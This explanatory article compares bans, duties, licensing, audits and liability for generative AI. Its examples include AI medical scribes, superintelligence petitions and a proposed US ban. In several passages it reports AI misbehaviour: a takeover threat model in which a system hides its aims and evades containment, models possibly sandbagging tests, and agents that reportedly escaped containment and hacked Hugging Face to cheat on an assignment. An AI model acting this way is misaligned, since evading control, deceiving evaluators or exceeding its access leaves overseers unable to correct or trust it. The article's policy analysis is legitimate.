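# Prohibiting generative AI or holding its developers to account: bans, enforceable obligations, audits and liability

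## What do prohibition, obligation, audit and liability mean for generative AI?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a prompt, which is a question or instruction from a person or another program. It became widely known after the American company OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and governments, courts and campaigners have argued since then about how to control it. Some people want a prohibition, which is a rule that a technology, capability or use may not exist or be offered, whatever precautions its maker takes. Others want enforceable obligations, which are legal duties whose breach an outsider can establish and an authority or court can penalise. An audit is an independent check of a company's claims, conduct or model against a stated criterion. Liability is a legal responsibility to pay for harm.

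### From training data to product

The company that trains a model and makes it available is its developer (European Union law says "provider"). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides the developer's work into stages. Staff and contractors first collect and clean very large amounts of text, images or sound, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, software runs these examples through a neural network, which consists of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. When the network makes a mistake, the software adjusts those strengths, called weights, to make the mistake less likely. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task. In post-training, developers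 shape the model's behaviour by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding the outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and code, the outputs that a program can verify. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The public usually uses a system rather than a model alone. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface and web access, and many systems include filters that block harmful requests or replies. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access through an API, a connection over which other companies' software sends prompts and receives outputs. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. A developer that keeps the weights can later correct, restrict or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall published weights. Companies also use models internally, where outsiders see very little,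 so a rule that applies only on release would not cover that use.

Generative AI is much harder to test than the older kind, which lawyers now call predictive AI. A lender's model, for example, has the single task of predicting whether applicants will repay. Its builders hold back some past loans whose outcome they know, run the model on them and count the mistakes. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that regulators built a decade of audit rules around this situation, in which the test has an obvious target, the inputs are limited and a second tester can repeat the result. By contrast, pre-training only teaches a language model to fill in missing words. Nobody can list the correct replies to every possible request, and even one request, such as summarising a meeting, has many acceptable answers. Testers rely instead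 on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, but a benchmark score is often a poor guide to how well the model will do a particular job.

A generative model can still be plainly wrong. A model error is an output or action that is false, harmful or contrary to what the developer said the model would do. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. If a summary of a medical appointment names a drug that nobody mentioned, a recording of the appointment will show the error. But what counts as correct depends on how the model is used, and the developer of a general model may never learn that.

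### One product, from developer to patient

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. A developer supplies the general model, and a scribe company builds it into a product. Abridge, for example, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 improved the specificity of its notes by 25% in relative terms, on Abridge's own quality measure. A clinic or hospital buys the product and a doctor uses it. The patient is the third party, because they signed none of the contracts between the others. The scribe company and the hospital are both deployers in the broad sense of organisations that use a model in their own product or work. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, uses the word more narrowly. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) explains that the scribe company would be the provider of an AI system under the Act, and only the hospital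 would be a deployer.

Suppose the note names the wrong drug. The developer could not have known about this consultation, but it could have made such errors rarer in post-training and told its customers how often they occur. The scribe company chose how to turn speech into text and text into a note, and errors enter at both steps. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of scribe technology, describes software that attributes words to the wrong speaker, so that the note records a doctor's question as a symptom the patient reported, or a relative's illness as the patient's own. The company could test for this on recorded consultations, and could keep every note out of the patient's record until a doctor approves it.

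Buyers can run tests too. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, gave all bidders the same two simulated consultations and had medical professionals judge the notes. All 20 AI scribes the agency later approved had made errors. Nine had invented information, 12 had recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 had missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two recordings. The test found these errors, but accuracy was worth only 20 points out of 530, against 159 for a presence in Ontario. Because no criterion had a minimum mark, a bidder could have scored zero on accuracy and still won approval.

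That left the doctor to check the notes. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents from several countries that bear on AI scribes, 13 of them directly. The direct guidance treats the clinician's check as the central safeguard, but the documents rarely specify what a reasonable check consists of or who provides the time for it. Ontario's doctors had guidelines telling them to review the notes, but the software was not required to make them confirm that they had. A fluent note may also discourage close reading. Provincial officials answered that they had no reports of patient harm linked to the roughly 5,000 doctors who use scribes, according to *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, an article by the law firm Gluckstein. That is only slightly reassuring, since a wrong note can look entirely normal.

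Contracts tend to shift responsibility from developers to their customers. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its services for tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. But OpenAI also agrees in its *Service terms* (2026) to indemnify API customers, with exceptions, against claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property. In Britain, official guidance quoted by the medical magazine Pulse warned that National Health Service (NHS) organisations might still be liable for claims over AI products, and advised them to settle each side's share of liability in the supplier contract. Patients take no part in negotiating these contracts, which is a good reason to have public rules.

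### What a ban can cover

Prohibiting the whole technology would make it unlawful to offer generative AI for any purpose. It would remove both the scribe and the chatbot that a parent asks for a funny birthday invitation, an example from *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023). The authorities would have to define generative AI but would not have to judge the risk of any particular product.

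A prohibition of a capability level forbids only models more capable than a set limit, as the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would. Enforcing it requires someone to measure capability. Laws that single out frontier models, the most capable of their time, usually identify them by the amount of computation used to train them, because an authority can verify it fairly easily. The EU AI Act sets such a threshold at 10^25 calculations, though models that cross it face extra duties rather than a ban. Wang and colleagues think computation is a poor proxy for danger, because the same threshold can catch a harmless climate model and miss a program that spreads misinformation but took little computation to train.

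A ban on a use makes some applications of a model illegal but leaves the model itself lawful. The EU AI Act bans certain practices in this way, and the Auditor General of Ontario criticised the province's AI strategy for not naming any uses that the government should rule out. This kind of ban affects deployers and users more than developers, because the same model can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes.

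An authority can also block one service in one country. Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023 and ChatGPT at the end of March. Rival chatbots stayed lawful in Italy, and people elsewhere kept using the blocked ones.

Any of these bans can be a pause, which ends on a set date or once a stated condition is met. None of them removes copies of a model's weights that people have already downloaded.

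### Duties short of a ban

Lawmakers who stop short of prohibition have roughly four tools, which the table lists from mildest to strictest.

| Tool | What the law demands | Example for an AI scribe | What would prove a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish specified facts or pass them on | The developer tells the scribe company how often its model invents details in summaries | A missing or false statement |
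| Duty of process | Take specified steps, whatever they turn up | The scribe company tests every new version on recorded consultations | No record of the test |
| Duty of result | Keep outcomes within a stated limit | No more than a fixed share of notes may name the wrong drug | An independent measurement above the limit |
| Licensing | Get approval before training or release | No company may sell a scribe until an authority has examined its error rate | A sale without approval |

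The EU AI Act relies heavily on the milder tools. It requires developers of general models to give technical information to the companies that build on them, and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, as Teichmann sets out. Safety frameworks, in which developers describe how they assess and limit severe risks, are duties of process wherever a law makes them binding. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, mostly by choice. Duties of result are harder to write for a general model, because a limit has to apply to something countable. Wrong drug names can be counted, but counting "errors" across everything people ask a chatbot would require first choosing which uses to sample.

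Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, describe a licensing regime in which a product is unlawful until its maker proves otherwise. Makers of high-risk AI would have to demonstrate security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability before sale, starting with the most troubling practices of the largest companies. How much a licence prohibits depends on the test. It amounts to a ban if no developer can pass, and to a disclosure requirement with a fee if every applicant can pass by filling in a form. Ontario's approved list for scribes was weaker than a licence, since health-care bodies could buy from outside it, but it shows the danger of a weak test, because a product could fail on accuracy and still be approved.

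Regulators also move products up and down this scale. In April 2025 NHS England told hospitals and clinicians to use only scribes registered as medical devices, according to the Auditor General. Fifteen months later NHS England announced in *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) that some scribes which only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review fall outside device regulation. Scribes meant to support diagnosis or treatment are still regulated as devices. The lighter rule depends on the clinician's review, which Atiku found to be loosely specified.

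Prohibition and obligation differ partly in degree, but there is also one difference in kind. An applicant can obtain a licence by producing evidence of safety, whereas a prohibition in the strict sense applies regardless of such evidence.

### Before harm and after it

Rules, licences and most audits are meant to work before anyone is harmed, while lawsuits and many fines come afterwards. A court may make a company pay for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care, or under strict liability, which applies however careful the company was. Product liability law draws on both ideas. Fines and lawsuits can also play a part before any harm occurs. A regulator can fine a company for skipping a safety test even if nobody was hurt, and the fear of a lawsuit is supposed to make companies run the test.

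Malgieri and Pasquale want much more control before AI systems are released. They think companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business and that money cannot put some wrongs right. A late ban can also cause harm. They support Italy's orders against Replika and ChatGPT but note that many users had come to depend on the services and suffered when they disappeared, so the regulator faced harm whether or not it acted.

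Early control is difficult because a developer cannot foresee most uses of a general model. SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed, would have made developers assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm. Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this reliably without knowing how deployers will adapt the model and who will use it. They would generally regulate applications, as would Hacker and colleagues, but they make an exception for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, where a remedy after the event may come too late. Control before sale is practical for a scribe, because its use is known and a test exists. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about the general model underneath.

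People often confuse audits with evaluations. An evaluation tests what a model does or can do, as when the medical professionals in Ontario marked sample notes. The Auditor General's office carried out an audit, comparing the government's conduct with stated criteria. It found, among other things, that 11 of the 20 approved companies had submitted no outside audit report or certificate on their security. An audit can use evaluations as evidence, and it can also show that someone ran a good evaluation and then ignored it.

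### Two senses of "reviewable"

People who ask for "reviewable" AI may mean that outsiders should be able to review the company. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) develops this idea for automated decisions on matters such as credit and welfare. It proposes that an organisation keep suitable records at every stage, from commissioning a system through design and testing to its use and effects, so that an auditor, regulator or court can later reconstruct what happened. Someone investigating the wrong drug in the scribe's note would want the recording, the model version, the draft and the doctor's corrections. An account of the model's inner workings would probably help less. The paper warns against "unwitting opacity", where staff don't think to record what a reviewer will need, and equally against handing over so much material that nobody can find anything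 in it.

"Reviewable" can also mean that courts can review the regulator's decisions. Cobbe and colleagues based their approach on judicial review in English administrative law, in which senior courts examine how public bodies reach their decisions. A developer that is refused a licence, or whose service a government blocks, can ask a court whether the authority had the legal power to act and followed a fair procedure. The judges do not normally decide for themselves whether the AI model is safe.

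A regulator that cannot see a developer's records has little evidence to present in court, so weak review of companies makes the regulator's own decisions easier to challenge. Under a ban, by contrast, an inspector only has to determine whether the prohibited model exists or is being offered, and does not have to judge the developer's precautions. Courts still have a role, because a developer can argue that its model falls outside the ban's definition.

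## Why do some people want generative AI prohibited?

Some people who want AI prohibited fear superintelligence, a future AI that would outperform all humans at nearly every mental task. Others object to the chatbots and image generators that companies already sell. Their arguments also support different restrictions. Fear of an irreversible catastrophe supports a ban on AI above some level of capability. The complaint that nobody can verify a model's safety supports strict licensing, or a ban where a single failure would be fatal. Objections to how developers collect data, or to errors they cannot remove, support bans on one way of building models or on particular uses. A ban on all generative AI is much harder to justify, because a campaigner has to consider all the harms together and show that no narrower rule would be enough.

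### Harm that nobody can undo

Fines and lawsuits work when a company can compensate its victims and other companies can learn from its mistake. Neither would be possible if a superintelligence escaped human control and killed everyone, so people who take that possibility seriously want governments to act before anyone builds one.

This is the reasoning behind the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published in October 2025. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports the work and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's announcement, lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural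 networks, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 names, among them Steve Bannon, an ally of Donald Trump.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, described its proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In effect it is a pause with no end date. Its conditions are also harder to meet than those of a licence, because the Statement names nobody to decide when scientists agree, and no developer can gain public support just by testing its model.

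The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults at the same time. It found that 64% agreed nobody should develop superintelligence until it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show this, because people who did not support the status quo may want many different things or have no view. The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports a preference for oversight like that of medicines, which is a form of licensing. In the institute's full analysis, majorities also thought the benefits were a good reason to develop advanced AI and the risks a good reason not to. The poll is better evidence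 that Americans want strict control than that they want a ban.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue the danger at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, break the argument into four claims:

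1. Developers can reach superintelligence with present techniques, because capability rises with computation and data and nothing blocks the way.
2. Such a system would not share human aims. Developers cannot specify or inspect the goals that training produces, almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, and a system that was merely indifferent to human survival could still kill everyone.
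3. It could overpower humanity and evade attempts to contain it.
4. Nobody would get a second try. The system would hide its aims until people had lost control, and the first lethal failure would be final.

The conclusion depends on all four claims, so someone who thought each was 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance of catastrophe at about 41%. That is well short of the certainty in the book's title, but a 41% chance of extinction, or even a far smaller one, would be ample reason for a ban. Critics therefore have to show that at least one of the claims is very unlikely, not just unproven.

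The evidence is mostly indirect. For the claim about goals, Barrett and colleagues cite experiments with the video game CoinRun, in which researchers trained a software agent on levels that always had a coin at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the end. Researchers dispute whether large language models acquire mistaken goals in the same way. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could answer every serious objection to the book's case.

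The case for signing the international treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose requires two claims beyond these four: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that countries need it now. Barrett and colleagues find that the book argues these two "far less fully". A government might instead act alone, or pay for research into training methods that produce safer systems. It might also wait, since a country can join later, just as it can withdraw after joining. But waiting is safe only if there will be some warning, and according to the fourth claim there will be none. Joining too early also has drawbacks, such as delaying medical advances and falling behind countries that stay out. The analysis is only a sketch, which the team made to test a method for documenting decisions, but the gap in the book's argument is real, because a government that believes in the danger still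 has to compare remedies.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, attacked the Statement on this point in an exchange recounted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball argued that a ban would fail without global coordination, and that a global body strong enough to enforce it would hold essentially unchecked power. Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Another supporter noted that governments already ban unsafe technologies without any such body. Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Tegmark's reply is a good defence of signing a petition, but it doesn't specify a law that a legislature could enact.

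None of this counts against ordinary chatbots. The institute itself wants controllable AI tools for health, energy and education.

### Safety that nobody can verify

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares superintelligence with the first nuclear test in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. He recalls that some of the scientists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that the risk was extraordinarily small and went ahead. Nobody can offer such a calculation for superintelligence, and leading AI scientists see no technical means of controlling it. Britain's AI Security Institute can evaluate companies' models only if the companies agree, so Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition to ban it everywhere.

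Some people want the law to forbid very capable models, rather than require developers to make them safe, because they think no inspector can find out whether a developer has met that duty. They argue that the duty is useless if inspectors cannot check compliance.

Barrett and colleagues give some support to the middle step. Licensing authorities routinely approve designs that nobody has built, relying on earlier versions, tests of components and mature theory. Superintelligence has no predecessors and no mature theory, so nobody can check claims about it against experience. This applies to predictions of disaster as much as to promises of safety, but supporters of a ban can answer that whoever wants to impose the risk should have to prove it acceptable. That seems fair when everyone's life is at stake, but it is less persuasive for an AI scribe, because a buyer can count its errors.

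A ban "until proven safe" never ends if nobody can ever prove safety. Ball found that condition more troubling than a plain "never", because it was unclear how existing research could continue under it. Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, concedes that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for an acceptable level of risk. Regulators approve medicines and aircraft on a similar basis, so his concession moves the argument from prohibition towards licensing.

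A licence can also depend on the precautions around a model. Barrett and colleagues acted out an imaginary robot maker's decision about using a Google model throughout the company, and found that they could not justify such wide use. They then restricted the model to writing code for the product development team, added controls on that code, and asked only for investment in further controls and evidence before any decision to deploy. These changes made the case workable in principle. But if models can deliberately underperform in tests, the company might repeat such reviews indefinitely and still have to decide without knowing whether the model was safe.

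Developing AI in steps works only if people notice the early failures and survive them. That is realistic for a coding tool, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it is for superintelligence. The inability to verify AI systems therefore supports prohibition only if their failures are also irreversible. By itself, it supports strict licensing.

### Rules that make a bad product respectable

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thinks the milder tools also shelter AI products from stricter rules, because they give the impression that lawmakers have done enough. In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues (2025) criticise transparency, technical fixes such as reducing bias, companies' own ethics codes, and individual control over personal data, as well as audits and certificates when nothing stronger backs them up. They argue that such measures take for granted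 that the product should exist. If it should not, they say, lawmakers ought to prohibit it rather than start with guardrails.

Facial recognition is a central example for Hartzog and colleagues. They accept that the safeguards in Maryland's law on police use of the technology may be meaningful, but they think the law also legitimised the practice. They argue that making the software equally accurate for every group would not help, because more accurate software is a better tool for surveillance. They want lawmakers to ask first whether a system should exist at all. Their position overlaps with that of the people who signed the Statement, but they call the debate about extinction a red herring.

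Hartzog and colleagues argue that weak rules delay strong ones, relying on examples and on the disappointing record of privacy law, but they do not measure the effect. Other examples suggest otherwise. The EU AI Act bans some practices and regulates others in the same law. Ontario's Auditor General audited how officials had chosen the province's approved AI scribes, and the audit made the scribes look worse.

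The paper's recommendations are also milder than its title. It accepts transparency, audits and work on bias as useful parts of a stronger system, and would prohibit only the most dangerous designs and uses. For the rest, it proposes duties of loyalty and care towards users, rules on design, and a right to sue. Lawmakers can use the argument to decide which question to ask first, but someone who wants to ban generative AI still needs a separate reason why the product is wrong.

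### Wrongs built into the product

Amnesty International, the human rights organisation, offers the best such reason against generative AI in its current form. Its *Violations in the Shell* (2026) starts from human rights law, which requires any interference with privacy to have a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, and to be necessary and proportionate to that aim. Developers scrape the web, using software to copy pages automatically and in bulk, and they collect personal information without people's knowledge or consent. Amnesty considers such indiscriminate collection disproportionate, as it does mass facial recognition. Most large commercial models cannot work without scraped data, so Amnesty concludes that they are unlawful by design and that states should prohibit them. It examined the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DeepSeek, so the ban could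 remove most of the famous products.

Even so, Amnesty wants to ban a way of building generative AI, not the technology itself. It calls the reliance on scraping a choice that is "not inevitable" and points to alternatives such as small language models, which developers often train on local or industry data. Its recommendation to states covers bulk collection "without protection against non-consensual collection of personal data", so a developer that filtered out personal data well enough might comply. The press release, Amnesty International's *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* (2026), omits that condition, and the ban as worded there would cover any bulk collection from the web.

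OpenAI told Amnesty that it excludes sources that aggregate large amounts of personal data and trains its models to refuse requests for private information. Amnesty did not verify this and left its findings unchanged. Someone would have to inspect the training data to check OpenAI's claims, so even this ban would depend on an audit.

The proposal has two other weaknesses. Amnesty International limits it to "standalone" products and leaves out generative features in, for instance, a word processor, although the same model trained on scraped data could power both. It also says in some places that the products "appear incompatible" with human rights law and in others that they are "fundamentally incompatible" with it. A court might well accept the weaker claim and order changes short of a ban.

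Writers and artists also complain that developers trained models on their work without asking. Taggart Tech's *GenAI* (2026), an essay that argues both sides in turn, describes this as plagiarism from millions of works at once. The opposing side replies that most of the material was freely available online and that no single output contains enough of any one source to count as plagiarism. That reply does not address consent, but buying licences is an obvious way for developers to settle both consent and payment without a ban. The *Yale Law Journal* essay *ARTificial* warns that expanding copyright to cover such grievances may harm society and the development of ethical AI.

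Another built-in fault is that generative AI makes errors nobody can eliminate. Cummings (2025), in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, argues that generative AI is inherently unreliable and should have no part in controlling or guiding weapons until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations. This condition would allow some errors, provided they were predictable. Developers may reply that filters and better training keep reducing the number of mistakes, but a commander would still need to know how often a weapon will fail and when. Someone writing a birthday invitation can simply correct the text. A medical scribe falls in between, since a wrong drug could kill but a doctor has a chance to notice the error. Errors that can't be eliminated are therefore a reason to ban particular uses, above all those where a mistake can kill before anyone can correct it.

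### The case against all of it

One argument for prohibition is that generative AI does damage even when it works as intended, so clean training data and fewer errors would not help. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) makes this claim about courts, universities, the press and democratic life. It argues that people who hand work to AI lose the skills the work would have taught them, and that automated decisions remove the moments when somebody might reflect or object. It also argues that people who deal with machines have less to do with one another, which weakens the shared purpose that institutions need. The criticism covers predictive AI, such as facial recognition, as well. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus admires the paper, but writes in *How Generative AI is destroying society* that he would like the word "Generative" in its title, because the criticism fits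 current approaches and not every possible AI.

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, while someone who cannot afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect AI help and no help. Reviewing the dispute in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Paul Horwitz suggests that Perlman is weighing costs against benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey see a threat so grave and irreversible that it calls for precaution. Horwitz adds that public trust in institutions was falling long before AI, which may only be speeding up the decline. Precaution is also easier to justify when the threat is sudden extinction than when it is gradual decay, because lawmakers who see courts or universities deteriorating can still restrict AI there. Hartzog and Silbey ask for rules to limit AI's spread rather than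 a total ban.

The last argument is cumulative, and the Taggart Tech essay makes it most bluntly. It adds pollution, misinformation, lost skills and reckless investment to the wrongs of scraping, and concludes that the harms outweigh the benefits by so much that only a ban makes sense. Some of these harms are easy to document. Amnesty International cites Google's own report of a 48% rise in greenhouse gas emissions since 2019, which it attributes to data centres and the supply chain. But a law on emissions or water use could deal with data centres directly, whatever software they run, and most of the other harms have narrower remedies too. A supporter of the ban can borrow from Hartzog and reply that governments will never pass the narrower laws, but in that case they seem even less likely to pass and enforce a total ban.

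Taggart Tech dislikes generative AI and refuses to use it, but opposes a national prohibition, partly because people would go on building and using the models anyway. Taggart Tech prefers to let organisations decide for themselves, as the programming-language projects Zig and Rust have done. Zig rejects all material written by language models, while Rust allows a few exceptions. Contributors who dislike either policy can take their code elsewhere much more easily than they could leave a country.

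## Could a prohibition be defined and enforced, and what would it cost?

A law that can send people to prison must define its terms more precisely than a petition needs to, so that people know in advance what they may not do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar attempted a definition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which they introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. Ten months earlier, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, had published a draft international agreement with a similar aim. The bill's main difficulty is its definitions, while the agreement would depend on inspecting chips and research in many countries.

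### What the American bill would forbid

The bill contains a prohibition, a pause and a licensing system. The prohibition covers superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines this as either any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or any system capable of destroying humanity or stripping it of power through a plan of its own.

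The sponsors had first set a lower threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from three weeks before, included systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day they announced their plan, OpenAI released a model called Astra. OpenAI's president said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals human reasoning, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Under the earlier wording, prosecutors might have had a case immediately.

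Nobody can safely test whether a system meets the second definition, because a positive result would itself be the catastrophe. The bill therefore also forbids systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen, writing in the American libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the first, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and mentions another, the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the list also includes helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of the six, even inside the company that built it.

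The bill covers internal use, so a developer couldn't avoid it by not releasing a dangerous model. The word "possess" may matter even more, because anyone who had downloaded the published weights of a model with a listed trait would apparently break the law by keeping them.

The pause is simpler. It would apply to systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, the threshold at which the EU AI Act imposes extra duties. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and obtain final approval before releasing a system to the public. Congress could prolong the pause indefinitely by withholding the department's funding, and a president who disliked the pause could end it quickly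 by filling the posts and issuing undemanding rules.

The department would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Sanders and Casar compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, explains as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter.

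Several employees of leading AI companies endorse the bill, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

### Does the bill already cover today's models?

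Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw models that leading developers already have, and the sponsors' statements support this. In their press release, they stated that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Sanders also cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped containment during a safety exercise. The agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment, which seems a clear example of the hacking trait.

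Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the increase (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

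Anthropic's safety framework has a similar threshold. It counts AI as having "dramatically accelerated" progress when the pace is double the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might reach this point imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings show that it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study. As Schlangen concedes, lawyers could still dispute whether a doubling is "great" acceleration, but the bill also covers a capacity to "automate" research, with no such qualifier.

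Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and welcomed the prospect of medical breakthroughs. His description fits the pause, which exempts smaller models, but not the ban on precursors, at least as Schlangen quotes it. A medical scribe may run on a general model that can also do AI research, and a hospital using that scribe would be deploying a forbidden system even though the scribe only drafts notes. The deception trait would cover even more systems if a court read it literally, because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie.

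The vague wording matters more because the penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A person is reckless if they knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk. Under this bill, the risk would be that a characteristic "could lead to" superintelligence, and an engineer would need to know how likely that must be before starting work.

A narrower law is possible. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs better AI, which then designs better AI still. The September bill uses the term once and does not define it. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute defines it as the full automation of AI research and development, with no human intervention. Present systems do not meet this definition, because people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. A ban in those terms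 would still allow the hospital's scribe, but it would take effect only once AI research no longer needed people, and an inspector might then have very little time to act.

Lawmakers could instead forbid developers to progress at more than, say, twice the earlier pace. But METR's estimate ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, so the same evidence is consistent with staying well within such a limit and with far exceeding it. No prosecutor could prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt with that estimate. A regulator who needed to meet only a lower standard of proof could still treat it as a reason to inspect a company or halt a training run. The precursors would probably work better as triggers for investigation than as crimes.

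### Counting calculations and inspecting chips

The pause avoids most of these disputes because an inspector can count calculations. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would take roughly a month to perform 10^25. An installation of that size uses as much electricity as a small town, and its owner has bought the chips from one of very few suppliers. An authority can look for the building, ask for the purchase records and check how long the machines ran.

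The count of training calculations becomes less useful as methods improve. If researchers halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 calculations using an eighth as many, which is well under the limit. Developers can also make an existing model more capable without adding to its training computation, by giving it better tools or more time on each problem.

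*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement meant to address such gaps. It would pause dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk, while keeping current, beneficial applications available. The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforces it. Members would cap the computation used for training and monitor chips and data centres to verify compliance. They would also restrict research, since a training method that needs less computation could make any cap ineffective. Finally, they would take measures against countries that did not join.

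Keeping current applications available makes the inspections harder, because data centres would stay open to run scribes and chatbots, and the same chips can train new models. Inspectors would have to tell training from ordinary use without reading patients' notes or copying a company's weights. The two can look alike, because in post-training a model often generates enormous numbers of answers for a program to mark. An agreement could make this easier by requiring companies to keep large groups of chips in known buildings and record what the chips run.

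Research is much harder to police than chips. A few people can work out a better training method on paper, and a government that tried to stop them would have to watch what they read, wrote and discussed. The government could more easily stop the large experiments that show whether an idea works, because those need chips.

The draft gives governments terms to examine, which fills part of the gap that Barrett and colleagues found in Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a treaty, but it does not show that a treaty is the best remedy. The politics are not encouraging either. Roll Call reported that in the week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

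### If other countries carry on

A ban in one country could move development elsewhere. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry sets its own rules based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary promises, but it does not address what foreign developers would do.

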